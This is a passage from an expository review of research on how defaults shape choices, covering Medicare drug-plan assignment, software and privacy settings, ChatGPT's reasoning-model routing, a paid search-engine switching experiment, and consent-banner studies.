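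*q* / (*q* + 1 − *p*)

The calculation doesn't require the same people to face both defaults, only two comparable groups.

Applying the result to everyone requires the further assumption that followers want the same things as consistent choosers, which depends on why they follow the default. The assumption holds if inattention is random, because followers are then a cross-section of the staff. But if people follow the default because they have little to gain from switching, followers are those with weak preferences, and they may tend to prefer the other option. In the diagnostic-data example, two thirds of consistent choosers wanted to share their data, compared with 40 percent of all users.

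Goldin and Reck compared people of the same age, sex, race and pay. This helps only as far as those characteristics account for the link between what people want and how easily a default sways them. Two employees of the same age and salary may still differ in their debts or in how soon they expect to leave the job.

### Drug insurance for low-income Americans

The most direct test of these models comes from Medicare Part D, a federal programme in which private insurers sell older Americans cover for prescription drugs. People on low incomes get extra subsidies that make some plans free. If they don't choose a plan, the government assigns them one of the free ones at random, and they can switch at the start of any month. Because the subsidies also cover nearly all other charges, the main difference between plans for these people is which drugs are covered. In *The Behavioral Foundations of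 Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) used records from 2007 to 2015 to study who left their randomly assigned plan and what happened to those who stayed.

Only 16 percent of people joining at 65 picked a different plan before their cover began. After five years, 45 percent had made a choice at least once, which is equivalent to about 8 percent of those who had not yet chosen doing so each year. Even among the sickest, no more than half had made a choice.

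Brot-Goldberg and colleagues tested whether people stayed because they disliked changing plans, using cases where the default was to change. When a plan raised its premium above the subsidy, the government moved everyone it had placed there to another random free plan, unless they objected. About 97 percent of people whose plan's premium ended up just above the subsidy switched, nearly all of them because the government moved them, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those whose premium ended up just below it. The people who were moved could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month, but only 0.5 percent went back to it within the year.

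The premium explains some of this. Switching also rose by about 20 percentage points among people who had once chosen the same plans themselves, and whom the government therefore did not move, when their plan stopped being free. The default therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the effect. An aversion to changing plans can't explain that, since the people the government moved changed plans by doing nothing.

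The new plan often suited people worse than their old one. Spending on their drugs fell by an average of 6.4 percent compared with people who kept their plan, and it stayed lower for at least two years. Some may have switched to a cheaper drug of the same type. Treating all drugs of a type as equally good, which they are not, would reduce the estimated fall to 2.1 percent.

The government assigned the new plans at random, and Brot-Goldberg and colleagues ranked each person's possible plans by how many of her existing prescriptions they covered. People assigned to a plan in the worst fifth cut their drug spending by 12.6 percent, and the others by 4.3 percent. If people weigh the gain from switching against the cost, many more of those in the worst fifth should have left their plans. But they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make a choice than people in the best fifth.

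The result is starkest for the tenth of people whose possible plans differed most. Those in the worst plans lost nearly 30 percent of their drug spending, or $1,112. Returning to their old plan would have cost at most $72 a year in premiums. If a dollar of drugs is worth a dollar to the patient, they gave up at least $1,040 by staying. Yet only 7.6 percent of them made a choice, compared with 3.4 percent of those in the best plans. Switching costs could explain this only if 3.4 percent of people face almost no cost, 4.2 percent face one between zero and $1,040, and 92.4 percent face a higher one. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find such a lopsided distribution implausible, though they can't rule it out.

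If people procrastinate naively, less effort would be enough to keep them from switching. A loss of $1,040 a year is about $87 a month. By the formula above, someone with a *b* of 0.7 would put off switching month after month if the effort felt like more than about $290. That is still a lot for going back to a plan she already knows. Naive procrastination also leaves the lopsided distribution unexplained, since worse plans should still have pushed more people to act.

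Another test compares the same people's behavior on two occasions. When an insurer withdrew a plan, the government reassigned everyone in it, including those who had chosen it. If each person had a fixed switching cost, those who chose once should nearly always choose again. On that assumption, the researchers expected only about 4 percent of people to choose on one occasion but not the other, but 26.5 percent did. Only about a quarter of those who had chosen the withdrawn plan themselves chose its replacement. The researchers estimate that lasting differences between people account for a third of the variation in who makes a choice, and passing circumstances for the rest. A switching cost that rises and falls with a person's health or energy could produce the same pattern, but they point out that such a variable cost would be practically indistinguishable from random attention.

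The results are also hard to explain with the basic inattention model. The government wrote to people before moving them, and many must have found out at the pharmacy that the new plan did not cover their prescription. Few people responded to these strong reminders. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest that many did not know that they could switch, or that another plan might cover the drug. If so, a reminder would have to explain the alternatives as well as draw attention to the problem.

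This account may also explain why earlier studies of health insurance estimated such high switching costs, averaging $2,032 a year in one by Benjamin Handel. Researchers inferred the cost from the money people gave up by staying, assuming people knew they were giving it up. Goldin and Reck cite two studies in which accounting for inattention reduces the estimated cost from thousands of dollars to hundreds.

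The Medicare findings are hard to reconcile with the pension records. Under opt-in at the firm that Carroll and colleagues studied, employees who wanted to save a lot joined sooner than those who wanted to save a little, as expected if people respond to what they stand to gain. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and keen savers may pay more attention to pensions. The Medicare result is stronger evidence because it comes from random assignment, but the people studied were older, poorer and often ill, and their alternatives were hard to understand.

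In these models, improving a default benefits everyone who keeps it, but it also leads some people who would have chosen for themselves to keep it instead. The argument for offset defaults and for using a bad default to force a choice depends on this second effect, which Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found to be close to zero in Medicare. Where people respond this little, an unattractive default does not prompt them to choose, and the best default is the one that best suits the people who keep it. Maine already assigns plans this way, matching people to plans that cover the drugs they have been taking.

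## Measurements of software in use: how many people change their settings

Most software settings matter less individually than the choice of a drug plan, but one program can have hundreds of them, and a single default can reach a billion people. Software companies can usually see which users change which settings, but they seldom publish this data. Most of the public evidence comes from volunteers who let researchers look at their settings, from interviews, and from figures that companies chose to announce.

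### Word's settings file

In the early days of the PC, Jared Spool, a specialist in how people use software, asked people to email his team the file in which Microsoft Word kept its settings. Several hundred did. Spool reports in *Do users change their settings?* that fewer than 5 percent of them had changed any of the program's 150 or more settings.

One of those settings was autosave, which saves a document while the user is working on it, so that a crash destroys less of it. It was off by default in that version of Word, so about 95 percent of these people were working without it. Spool's team interviewed some of them, and all said they assumed Microsoft had a reason for turning it off. Spool thought so too, since frequent saving might have slowed down a computer that ran on floppy disks. But friends in the Office group asked around and learned that a programmer had filled the settings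 file with zeroes, which meant "off", as a stopgap. He had expected someone to give him the real defaults later, but nobody did.

These users had treated the default as an implied recommendation, as participants did in McKenzie's organ-donation experiments. They had no way of knowing that, in this case, nobody had recommended anything.

Spool's count is a weak measurement because he gives no date, no exact number of files and no account of how he found his volunteers. He says that later versions of the exercise gave consistent results, but doesn't report them. However, people who can find a settings file and email it to a stranger are probably more comfortable with computers than the average Word user, and so more likely to change their settings. That bias would strengthen his finding that few users do.

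Programmers and designers almost always changed something, often more than 40 percent of the options and sometimes 80 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of the whole sample had changed anything, so it can't have included many programmers or designers. Spool tells software designers that their own habits are a poor guide to their users' habits, which seems right even if the 5 percent figure is wrong.

In *The Power of the Default*, Platt (2011) gives programmers the same advice, using the example of Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office. Anyone could turn Clippy off in a few clicks, yet crowds cheered when Microsoft announced in 2001 that it would no longer appear by default. It remained available as an option for another six years. Platt has no figures on how many people had already turned it off, and some of those who cheered may have done so years earlier.

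### Google's record of searches and viewing

Google lets account holders choose whether it logs their searches, their movements and the videos they watch. *Privacy Perceptions and Behaviors of Google Personal Account Holders in Saudi Arabia* (Alashwali, 2023) reports interviews with 30 people about these controls. Many were only vaguely aware of the controls, and most had never used them. *Users' Activity Logs* (Alashwali, 2026) analyses the same interviews, which took place in August 2021.

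At the time, a new Google account logged web activity and YouTube history by default, but not location. Google kept the web log for 18 months and the YouTube log for 36. Most participants had left the defaults alone, and most said they would prefer Google to delete the logs sooner. "Most" in this paper means 55 to 75 percent, or 17 to 22 of the 30 participants. Each group therefore had at least 17 people, so at least four people must have been in both. For them, the retention period looks like a low-value setting, though they may never have thought about it until the interviewer asked.

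The participants often cited risk as a reason for leaving settings alone. One said they opened the account settings only when something went wrong. Another thought a change would make no difference. A third was afraid of breaking their email, a fear Platt had also listed a decade earlier. This fear is close to the regret Samuelson and Zeckhauser described.

Some participants had better reasons to keep the logs. They used the logs to find a page or video again, or to check what their children had been watching. One said they would never turn on automatic deletion for YouTube.

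Others had tried to protect their privacy but had used the wrong control. They deleted their browser history or browsed in private mode, neither of which erases what Google has already saved in the account. Counting changed Google settings would misclassify these people as passive, although they had acted and may have believed they had done enough.

A sample of thirty people recruited through a university mailing list, WhatsApp groups and social media can't show how common this is, but larger surveys that Alashwali reviews had similar results. In one, 36 percent of participants had visited the Google page that shows the logs. Telling people that a control exists evidently doesn't get most of them to use it, since in another survey 67.9 percent of the smart speaker owners who knew they could delete their recordings had never done so.

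### What Facebook users think their settings are

Early figures for social networks are as lopsided as Spool's. In a 2005 sample of more than 4,000 Facebook profiles, only 0.06 percent were limited to friends. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) cites a 2008 finding that more than 99 percent of Twitter users had kept the default, which showed everyone their name, location, biography and list of followers. Many Twitter users presumably wanted strangers to find them, so this figure is weak evidence of inertia.

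Facebook users were less passive. *Private Date Exposure in Facebook and the Impact of Comprehensible Audience Selection* (2015) reports that only 43.6 percent of the profile fields that Facebook made public by default were still public. When the researchers gave people a clearer tool for choosing who could see what, many used it, but the total amount of visible content did not change dramatically. Some people had apparently been showing more than they wanted and others less.

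People who change a setting can still choose the wrong one. In *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, Liu, Gummadi and colleagues asked 200 Facebook users in 2011 who they thought could see their content and compared the answers with the actual settings. The answers matched the settings only 37 percent of the time. When they didn't match, the content was nearly always visible to more people than the user expected.

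Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues made a similar comparison in January and February 2023, reported in *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* (2025). They paid 195 American Facebook users to install a browser extension that read 18 settings from their accounts. For each setting, participants said what they thought it was, saw its actual value, and then rated how much this worried them.

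Every participant got at least one of the 18 settings wrong, and the average participant got 5.74 wrong. Eighty percent knew who could send them friend requests. For each of the other settings, 30 to 57 percent were wrong or did not know, which the researchers also counted as a mismatch. Many thought that only they could look up their profile by email address or phone number, but their friends or even everyone could. The default for both settings was "Everyone".

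By this count, participants were right about two thirds of the time, compared with 37 percent in 2011. The difference does not prove progress, because Lowens and colleagues asked about different settings, including several on advertising. They also picked settings that had surprised people in earlier interviews, which would tend to increase mistakes.

The study also does not show how many people change their settings. Lowens and colleagues had no record of whether a participant had ever changed a particular setting, and they did not ask because people's memories of such changes are unreliable. Facebook has also changed its defaults repeatedly, so an account whose posts go only to friends may belong to someone who chose that audience or to someone who joined when it was the default. The same doubt applies to the 43.6 percent in the 2015 study.

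The 2023 data are evidence against the idea that a person who leaves a setting alone has accepted it. Someone who wrongly thinks that strangers can't find her by phone number has no reason to look for the control. But a mistaken belief isn't always harmful. On average, participants were neutral about their real settings, though they were more concerned about a few, such as Facebook using their activity to target advertising on other sites. Their trust in Facebook fell after they saw the full list.

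### Smartphone settings that use more power and data

Researchers can also audit the defaults themselves, without measuring how many people keep them. *Environmental (in)considerations in the Design of Smartphone Settings* (Thibault, Mosesso and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of the menus of three mobile operating systems and nine apps, which found 96 settings that affect energy use, data use or the life of the device. The default was the most intensive option for 61 of them, or 64 percent.

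This pattern is weaker than it may sound. If every setting were an on-off switch and designers had chosen each default by coin toss, about 48 of the 96 defaults would be the most intensive option. The actual count of 61 is clearly higher, but the other 35 settings had a more frugal default. Settings with more than two options would lower the number expected by chance and make the pattern more striking. "Most intensive" is also relative to the other options in the same menu, so the audit gives no estimate of how much energy the defaults waste.

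Some intensive defaults are surely what people want. Android takes photographs at the highest resolution unless the user lowers it, and many owners would object to anything else. Thibault and colleagues point out, however, that image quality now depends more on processing than on the number of pixels. Other defaults are harder to defend. One participant in their workshops discovered that her phone's battery saver was off by default, and that when she turned it on, it started in its least frugal mode.

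The menus do little to help people who would prefer to use less energy. At the time of the audit, the chat app Discord listed video upload quality under "Chat", and Twitter listed automatic video playback under "Accessibility". In two workshops with a total of 18 people, participants struggled to name any setting with an environmental effect. One knew how to stop his phone from uploading every photo to the company's servers, but had left this on because he didn't know it used energy outside his phone.

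These settings may count as harmful in the sense used in the first section, because much of the harm falls on other people. Thibault and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of YouTube use is for music. Sending only the sound for those streams would reduce emissions by about as much as running a data centre on renewable energy. A listener with her phone in her pocket gains nothing from the video but loses very little by streaming it, so she has almost no reason to change the setting.

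### Which ChatGPT model answers by default

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can reply at once or use a *reasoning model*, which works through the question before answering. Reasoning can take minutes but usually gives better answers to hard questions. Until August 2025, people who wanted it had to pick a reasoning model from a menu.

Very few ChatGPT users switched to a reasoning model themselves. Willison (2025) quotes figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released on 10 August, just after the company launched GPT-5. Before the launch, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of paying Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. GPT-5 came with a *router*, software that decided whether to send each question to a fast model or a reasoning one. The shares then rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of Plus subscribers.

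The increases of at least 6 percentage points for free users and 17 for subscribers can't be attributed to the default alone, because too much else changed in the same week. OpenAI had launched new models, which curious people would have tried, and had removed the older ones from the menu. Fortune (2025) reports that after complaints the company brought back the main older model for some subscribers, fixed faults in the router and raised its usage limits. Higher limits alone could increase the number of people who use reasoning on a given day. No group of users kept the old menu for comparison.

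The figures from before and after the launch also measure different things. The earlier figure counts people who chose a reasoning model, while the later one includes people whom the router sent to one, some of whom may have resented the wait. The 93 percent of free users who did not use reasoning on a given day had not opted out of it, since most had probably asked questions that the router classified as easy. These numbers don't show how many people would have kept reasoning if it had been on for every question.

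The earlier figures are more informative than the rise. They show that a menu visible to every user was not enough to get people to try a slower and better model. They still need careful reading, because a person who used reasoning once a week would be counted on only one day in seven, and someone who used ChatGPT for recipes may not have needed it.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that the change was made "to maximize choice" and that free users would get the fast model by default but could still select reasoning from a menu. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports a different explanation from a source who said that automatic switching had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning took so long. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred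 the standard chat.

If the router caused the increase in August, the share of free users on reasoning models should have dropped sharply after OpenAI withdrew it in December. Figures from the weeks before and after the withdrawal would test this better than Altman's, because people had had the router for four months by then, although OpenAI released another new model on the same day.

The default has changed several times since.

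| Date | Free and Go users | Plus and Pro users |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Choose reasoning from a menu | Choose reasoning from a menu |
| August 2025 | Router decides | Router decides |
| December 2025 | Fast model, unless they select "Thinking" | Router decides |
| August 2026 | Fast model, with a new "Think" button | New slider for the amount of thought; automatic switching continues |
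| September 2026 | No change | Automatic switching ends, except for safety reasons |

(Go did not exist in every country throughout this period, so the first two rows apply mainly to free users.)

By late October 2026, individual users on all of these plans had to ask for more reasoning themselves. OpenAI's pages were inconsistent about which fast model free users were getting. The release notes list GPT-6 Luna, from 8 October, while *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from the end of that month, still lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna. With either model, a free user had to press "Think" to get a more considered answer.

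A default like this can also change while the user's settings stay the same. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time its reasoning model spent on a question at the "Standard" level, saying that users preferred faster answers, and made another small cut in February. When it introduced GPT-6, it moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model, but kept people who had picked GPT-5.6 on that model.

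These changes can be improvements. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a test on financial, medical and legal questions in which the new free default was about 62 percent less likely than GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier fast model, to give an answer with at least one factual error. Free users got that benefit without changing a setting. The comparison does not show how much better their answers would have been if they had pressed "Think".

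### Limits for teenagers on Instagram and TikTok

In September 2024, Instagram began moving users under 18 into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and restrict who can send them messages. Instagram's owner, Meta, said in April 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions.

The 97 percent figure is less remarkable because anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings. It combines teenagers who were content, teenagers who did not want to ask and teenagers whose parents refused, and like any low opt-out rate, it does not show approval. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds can change the settings themselves, so their rate would be more informative about the default. Meta's figure leaves them out, along with children who gave a false age when they signed up.

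TikTok's default time limit for teenagers better illustrates how people can keep a setting without changing their behavior much. In 2023, the company set a daily limit of 60 minutes for every user under 18. Teenagers who reach it can enter a passcode to keep using the app. In October 2024, NPR reported, based on documents in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, that in TikTok's own tests of the tool, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

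A cut of a minute and a half is little more than 1 percent, and average use was still far above the limit. A teenager could keep the 60-minute setting for years without ever stopping at 60 minutes, because TikTok's design included a passcode for continuing past the limit. Pension savers, by contrast, had to take a separate step to undo their default, such as cashing out an account.

### Apple's tracking question and two-step login

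Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to request permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. The user can allow tracking or ask the app not to track. Previously, apps could use the phone's advertising identifier unless the owner opted out in the settings menu.

In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that only about 4 percent of daily users in the United States allowed tracking. Other firms soon published rates several times higher. Much of the difference comes from whom they counted. A firm can divide the number of people who agree by the number who use an app or by the number who have seen the question, which leaves out anyone who has set their phone to refuse all such requests. Even in the higher estimates, a majority usually refused.

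Apple's box is close to an active choice, since the app can't track until the user answers, and hundreds of millions of people who had never opened the old menu saw it. Their refusals suggest that many people who had left tracking on did not want it. The wording may have influenced them, however. Advertisers would have chosen a different word from "track", and the box gives the benefits of tracking much less prominence than the request.

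Default security settings can help people who would not have changed the settings themselves. Two-step login requires something besides a password, such as a tap on a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get into an account. Google had offered it for years, but one of its engineers said in 2018 that fewer than 10 percent of active accounts used it. In 2021 the company began turning it on automatically, and by February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people. Google reported that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half.

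Google began with accounts that already had a suitable backup method, such as a registered phone, and reported no comparison with similar accounts it had left alone, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But the protection, like a green electricity tariff, keeps working without any further decision by the user. A default time limit on TikTok can have much less effect, because a teenager can dismiss it every evening.

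### Which settings people do change

The audience for a Facebook profile is one of the few settings in this evidence that people seem to have changed in large numbers without a prompt. In the research that Alashwali reviewed for the 2026 paper, people use the controls over what other users can see considerably more than they did in the early years of social media, but most still ignore the controls over what the company collects. One likely reason is that people get feedback when they share something too widely. A colleague may mention a photograph the next day, whereas nothing noticeable happens when a company keeps someone's search log for 18 months instead of three.

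Making a setting easy to see is not enough to get people to change it. ChatGPT's model menu was on the screen every time a free user typed a question, yet fewer than 1% chose a reasoning model on a given day. A fast answer doesn't show what a slower one would have contained, much as Word gave no sign that autosave was off until the computer crashed.

Far more people change a setting when the software prompts them to choose, as Apple's did, or when the default keeps interrupting them. ChatGPT has a health feature that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps. According to OpenAI, more than 70 percent of the feature's users had chosen to let ChatGPT use this data without asking for permission each time. That is a far higher rate of change than in any of the privacy audits, and these users chose less protection. Some were probably happy to share the data, and some may just have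 been tired of being asked.

In September 2026, OpenAI cited the 70 percent as its reason for changing the default. ChatGPT now uses data from new health connections without asking each time, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting for all connected apps. It still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing the data to someone. If new users are like the earlier ones, up to 30 percent of them would rather be asked. They can turn the questions back on in a menu, but they no longer see a regular prompt reminding them that the setting exists.

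## Randomised experiments on search engines, consent banners, feeds and autoplay

Random assignment can separate the effect of a new default from that of a new product launched alongside it, which the ChatGPT figures could not do. Software companies constantly run randomised tests on their users but publish few of the results, so some academic researchers pay volunteers to install a browser extension, a small add-on program that can change what some volunteers see and record what all of them do next.

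### Asking Google users to choose, and paying them to try Bing

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches. It is the default search engine in Google's own browser, Chrome, and Google pays other companies to make it the default in theirs. Microsoft's browser, Edge, defaults to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. People may use Google because they prefer it, because they never think about the default, or because they have never tried anything else. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

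In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited American adults who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop, and 2,354 of them installed the extension. The results cover the 1,461 who had made at least ten searches in the preceding weeks, consistently used one search engine and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of this group used Google, and the researchers divided these Google users at random.

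| Group of Google users | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them to the setting | 2.5% |
| Two weeks on Bing | Paid those who agreed to use Bing for two weeks, then gave them the same active choice | 22% |
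| Default change | Paid those who agreed to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

(The shares for the last two groups include people who turned the payment down.)

The active choice raised Bing's share by only 1.2 percentage points, or about two people in a group of 149. Hardly any of these Google users had been meaning to switch to Bing but hadn't got around to it.

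Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users offered $10 to use it for two weeks, 58 percent switched. When the payment ended and the researchers asked which search engine they wanted, 33 percent of those who had switched chose to keep Bing. In a later survey, 66 percent of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give both answers). On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating among people who accepted the $10 rose by 0.53 over the two weeks, from a starting point of −1.43.

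Allcott and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to experience. But these people were already using Bing by the time of the second question, so status quo bias could also have contributed. Another comparison in the experiment partly tests this. The researchers paid some Bing users to try Google, and afterwards Google had 16 percent of that group's searches, compared with 18 percent among Bing users who had only made an active choice. If people simply chose whatever they were using at the time, Google's share should have been clearly higher in the paid group. However, each group had only about 30 people.

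People in the default-change group were not asked the second question. Four in five accepted the $10. Of those, 66 percent were still using Bing after one week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. When the researchers asked people who had stayed why, 38 percent said they wanted to keep using Bing, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. If those answers hold for everyone who stayed, nearly a fifth of the people who took the money were still using Bing after two months because they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

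The researchers also varied the payment for the two weeks. Bing's share was 31 percent with an offer of $1, 64 percent with $10 and 74 percent with $25. Many people evidently care little which search engine they use, but about a quarter would not give up Google for two weeks even for $25.

For half of the people offered $10, the extension also reversed the order of Bing's results on every page, and they were not told. Those who had accepted the offer noticed that the results were worse, because they rated Bing lower and clicked on fewer results. Yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from no fall to a fall of 9 points. The reversal lowered people's ratings of the relevance of Bing's links by slightly more than ordinary use had raised them. Google users therefore seem to have expected, before the experiment, that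 Bing's normal results would be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

### Estimating why people stay

To predict the effects of policies they could not test, Allcott and colleagues built a model of search-engine choice. It combines the switching costs and inattention described earlier with mistaken beliefs about quality. In simplified form, the share of people who use something other than their browser's default is

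*s* = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*q* − *c*)

where *φ* is the share of people who never consider the choice, *q* is how good the alternative seems compared with the default, and *c* is the switching cost. *S* is the share of attentive people who would pick the alternative, which grows as *q* grows or *c* shrinks.

Each treatment helps isolate one part of the formula. An active choice removes inattention and the switching cost, which leaves *S*(*q*). Two weeks of paid use changes *q* by replacing a guess with experience. People in the default-change group also had some experience, but nobody later asked them to choose, so the gap between their 40 percent and the other group's 22 percent mostly reflects *φ*.

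The estimated switching cost is 0.4 cents per two weeks. About 34 percent of people are permanently inattentive, and the others have an 82 percent chance of considering the choice in any two-week period. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and after trying it, $2.99. This 21-cent drop can change many people's choice because many are close to indifferent between search engines.

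The estimate of *φ* is more secure than the estimate of *c*, the switching cost, which rests mainly on a difference of a couple of people between the active-choice and control groups. "Permanently" may also overstate the result, because the study lasted two months and some of those who had not moved back might do so within a year. But the main pattern agrees with the Medicare records, where a large loss did little to make people leave an assigned plan.

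### What different defaults would do to the search market

Allcott and colleagues then used the model to simulate changes to the American desktop market, after adjusting for Edge being more common there than in their sample.

| Simulated policy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | None |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Active choice in both Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
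| Bing as the default in both browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| The same, with a choice screen in Chrome after two weeks | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone attentive and fully informed, with no switching cost | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

A Bing default would cut Google's share sharply, largely because many people would never think to change it. On Chrome, the 34 percent of users who never consider the choice would stay with Bing, as would 18 percent of the rest, who would prefer it after trying it. Together they make up about 46 percent of Chrome users. Most of those who never consider the choice would be better off with Google, some much better off, and their losses account for the $73.

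That figure assumes that nobody valued their preference at more than $25 for two weeks, the most the experiment offered, even though some people refused every offer. Doubling that cap raises the estimated loss to about $110 a year.

Adding a choice screen after two weeks removes nearly all of the loss. People who prefer Google use Bing only briefly, and in the model this happens once every six years, when they replace their computer. Google's share still falls by 15 percentage points, because some people find they like Bing. Their gain is tiny, since most were already nearly indifferent. The case for this policy therefore depends on benefits the model leaves out, such as stronger competition for advertisers.

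Asking everyone to choose, on Edge as well as Chrome, would give consumers 92 percent of the largest possible gain while slightly raising Google's share. Almost all of the gain would go to Edge users, about $42 each per year, because many of them have Bing by default and would prefer Google. By this measure, Bing in Edge is a low-value default for a larger share of users than Google in Chrome. But the sample included only about 66 Edge users, too few for much confidence in the dollar figure.

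The experiment covered only desktop computers, and changing a search engine may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general, and all of them had agreed to install tracking software for money. People like that may respond more to a $10 offer and find a settings page more easily. In a simulation, giving Bing access to Google's click data had almost no effect on market shares, but the researchers describe that analysis as more speculative than the rest.

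Several of the researchers have ties to Google or Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied Bing data. Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. The results don't clearly favor either company, since most people preferred Google but also underrated Bing.

### Consent banners

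People use search engines every day and can learn about them. A *consent banner* is a box on a website that requests permission to store cookies, small files that let companies recognise the same browser later. Most people see the banner as an obstacle to reaching the page.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which people in Britain visited eight invented news sites, having been told they were rating the designs. Each site had a banner that asked to track the visitor but mentioned no benefit of agreeing. The first experiment, with 228 people, used three methods to favor agreement. Some banners had "Agree" already selected, some showed the "Agree" button in blue, and some hid the option to refuse behind a button labelled "Manage options". The eight sites covered every combination of the three methods,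 including none.

None of the manipulative designs had a detectable effect. People agreed 93.8 percent of the time, and only 4 percent of participants gave different answers on different sites. Because nearly everyone agreed anyway, the designs had little room to raise the rate.

In the second experiment, with 255 other people, the researchers used the same methods to favor refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2 percent. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that a person would refuse, and hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about two and a half. The blue button again made no detectable difference.

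The higher refusal rate with the second set of banners doesn't necessarily reflect what people wanted. When Graßl and colleagues later asked participants what they had chosen, the answers were wrong for 2.6 percent of decisions in the first experiment and 15.3 percent in the second. Some people had probably clicked where "Agree" usually is and refused without noticing. About 40 percent of the time, they had not read the text.

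Graßl and colleagues suspect that everyday browsing has trained people to agree to consent requests, because many sites block anyone who refuses. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning from an earlier survey that this habit and small samples weaken many banner experiments.

Studies on real websites avoid some of these problems. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors, who had come to read the site, not to take part in research. It estimates that fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively agree to cookies from other companies if every box started unticked.

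In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin report a very different result from the United States. Their browser extension showed 563 people one of six banners, chosen at random, each time they reached a new website. Where it could, it passed their answer on to the site so that the choice took effect. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. When the banner showed every option and favored neither accepting nor rejecting, they accepted all cookies 65 percent of the time on the assigned sites and 61 percent in their own browsing.

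Most of the gap between 0.1 and 61 percent probably comes from how much effort consent took and who was included in the percentages. Visitors to the German site could ignore the notice and carry on reading, and agreeing to everything meant ticking several boxes. The American banner had a single button for accepting everything, and its percentages cover only banners that people answered or closed.

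The table gives approximate results for participants' own browsing. The small remainder chose individual types of cookie.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options shown, neither favored | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Accept" listed first | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| "Reject" hidden behind a settings button | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept" hidden behind a settings button | 18% | 23% | 52% |

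Hiding an option had a much larger effect than changing its position. Graying out the other buttons had no detectable effect beyond that of listing "Accept" first. Hiding "Reject" cut rejections by about two thirds, even though the option was still only a couple of clicks away. When the banner hid "Accept", most people who would have accepted closed the banner instead of looking for the option or rejecting cookies.

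Closing a consent banner leaves the website's default in place, which on most American sites is to collect the data. But 52.2 percent of participants thought that closing a banner rejected cookies, and only 21.7 percent thought that it accepted them.

People closed 8 percent of neutral banners on the assigned sites and 22 percent in their own browsing. Farronato and colleagues reclassified each closed banner by what that person believed closing it would do. By this measure, people meant to accept in 63 percent of choices on the assigned sites and 62 percent in their own browsing, and meant to reject in 30 percent in both. Their wishes hardly differed between the two settings, but they put less effort into expressing them when they had something else to do.

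Farronato and colleagues also found that the average participant spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner and visited 53 sites a week. If every site had a banner, that would take about six and a half minutes a week, worth about $4 at the average American wage. In their simulations, the best banner shows every option and treats closing it as acceptance, which would be worth about $0.60 a week more to each user than the usual American design, which hides "Reject". Clearly explaining what happens when people close the banner would add $0.20. A single browser setting that applies a user's choice to every site would add another $3.70, nearly all of it from saved time. One setting would suit most people fairly well, because their choices depended far more on who they were than on which site they were visiting.

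The ranking of banners is less certain than the time saved. An acceptance default ranks higher mainly because most participants wanted to accept, and people who let researchers record their browsing may mind tracking less than others do. The calculation also leaves out any effect of one person's data on others. A later version of the paper, Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, reports similar attitudes to privacy in a separate American sample and a European one. This makes it less likely that the participants were unusual, though people who express the same attitudes can behave differently.

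### Ranked and chronological feeds

Social networks also set a default order for posts. Facebook, Instagram and X normally rank posts by a prediction of what will interest each user. The main alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

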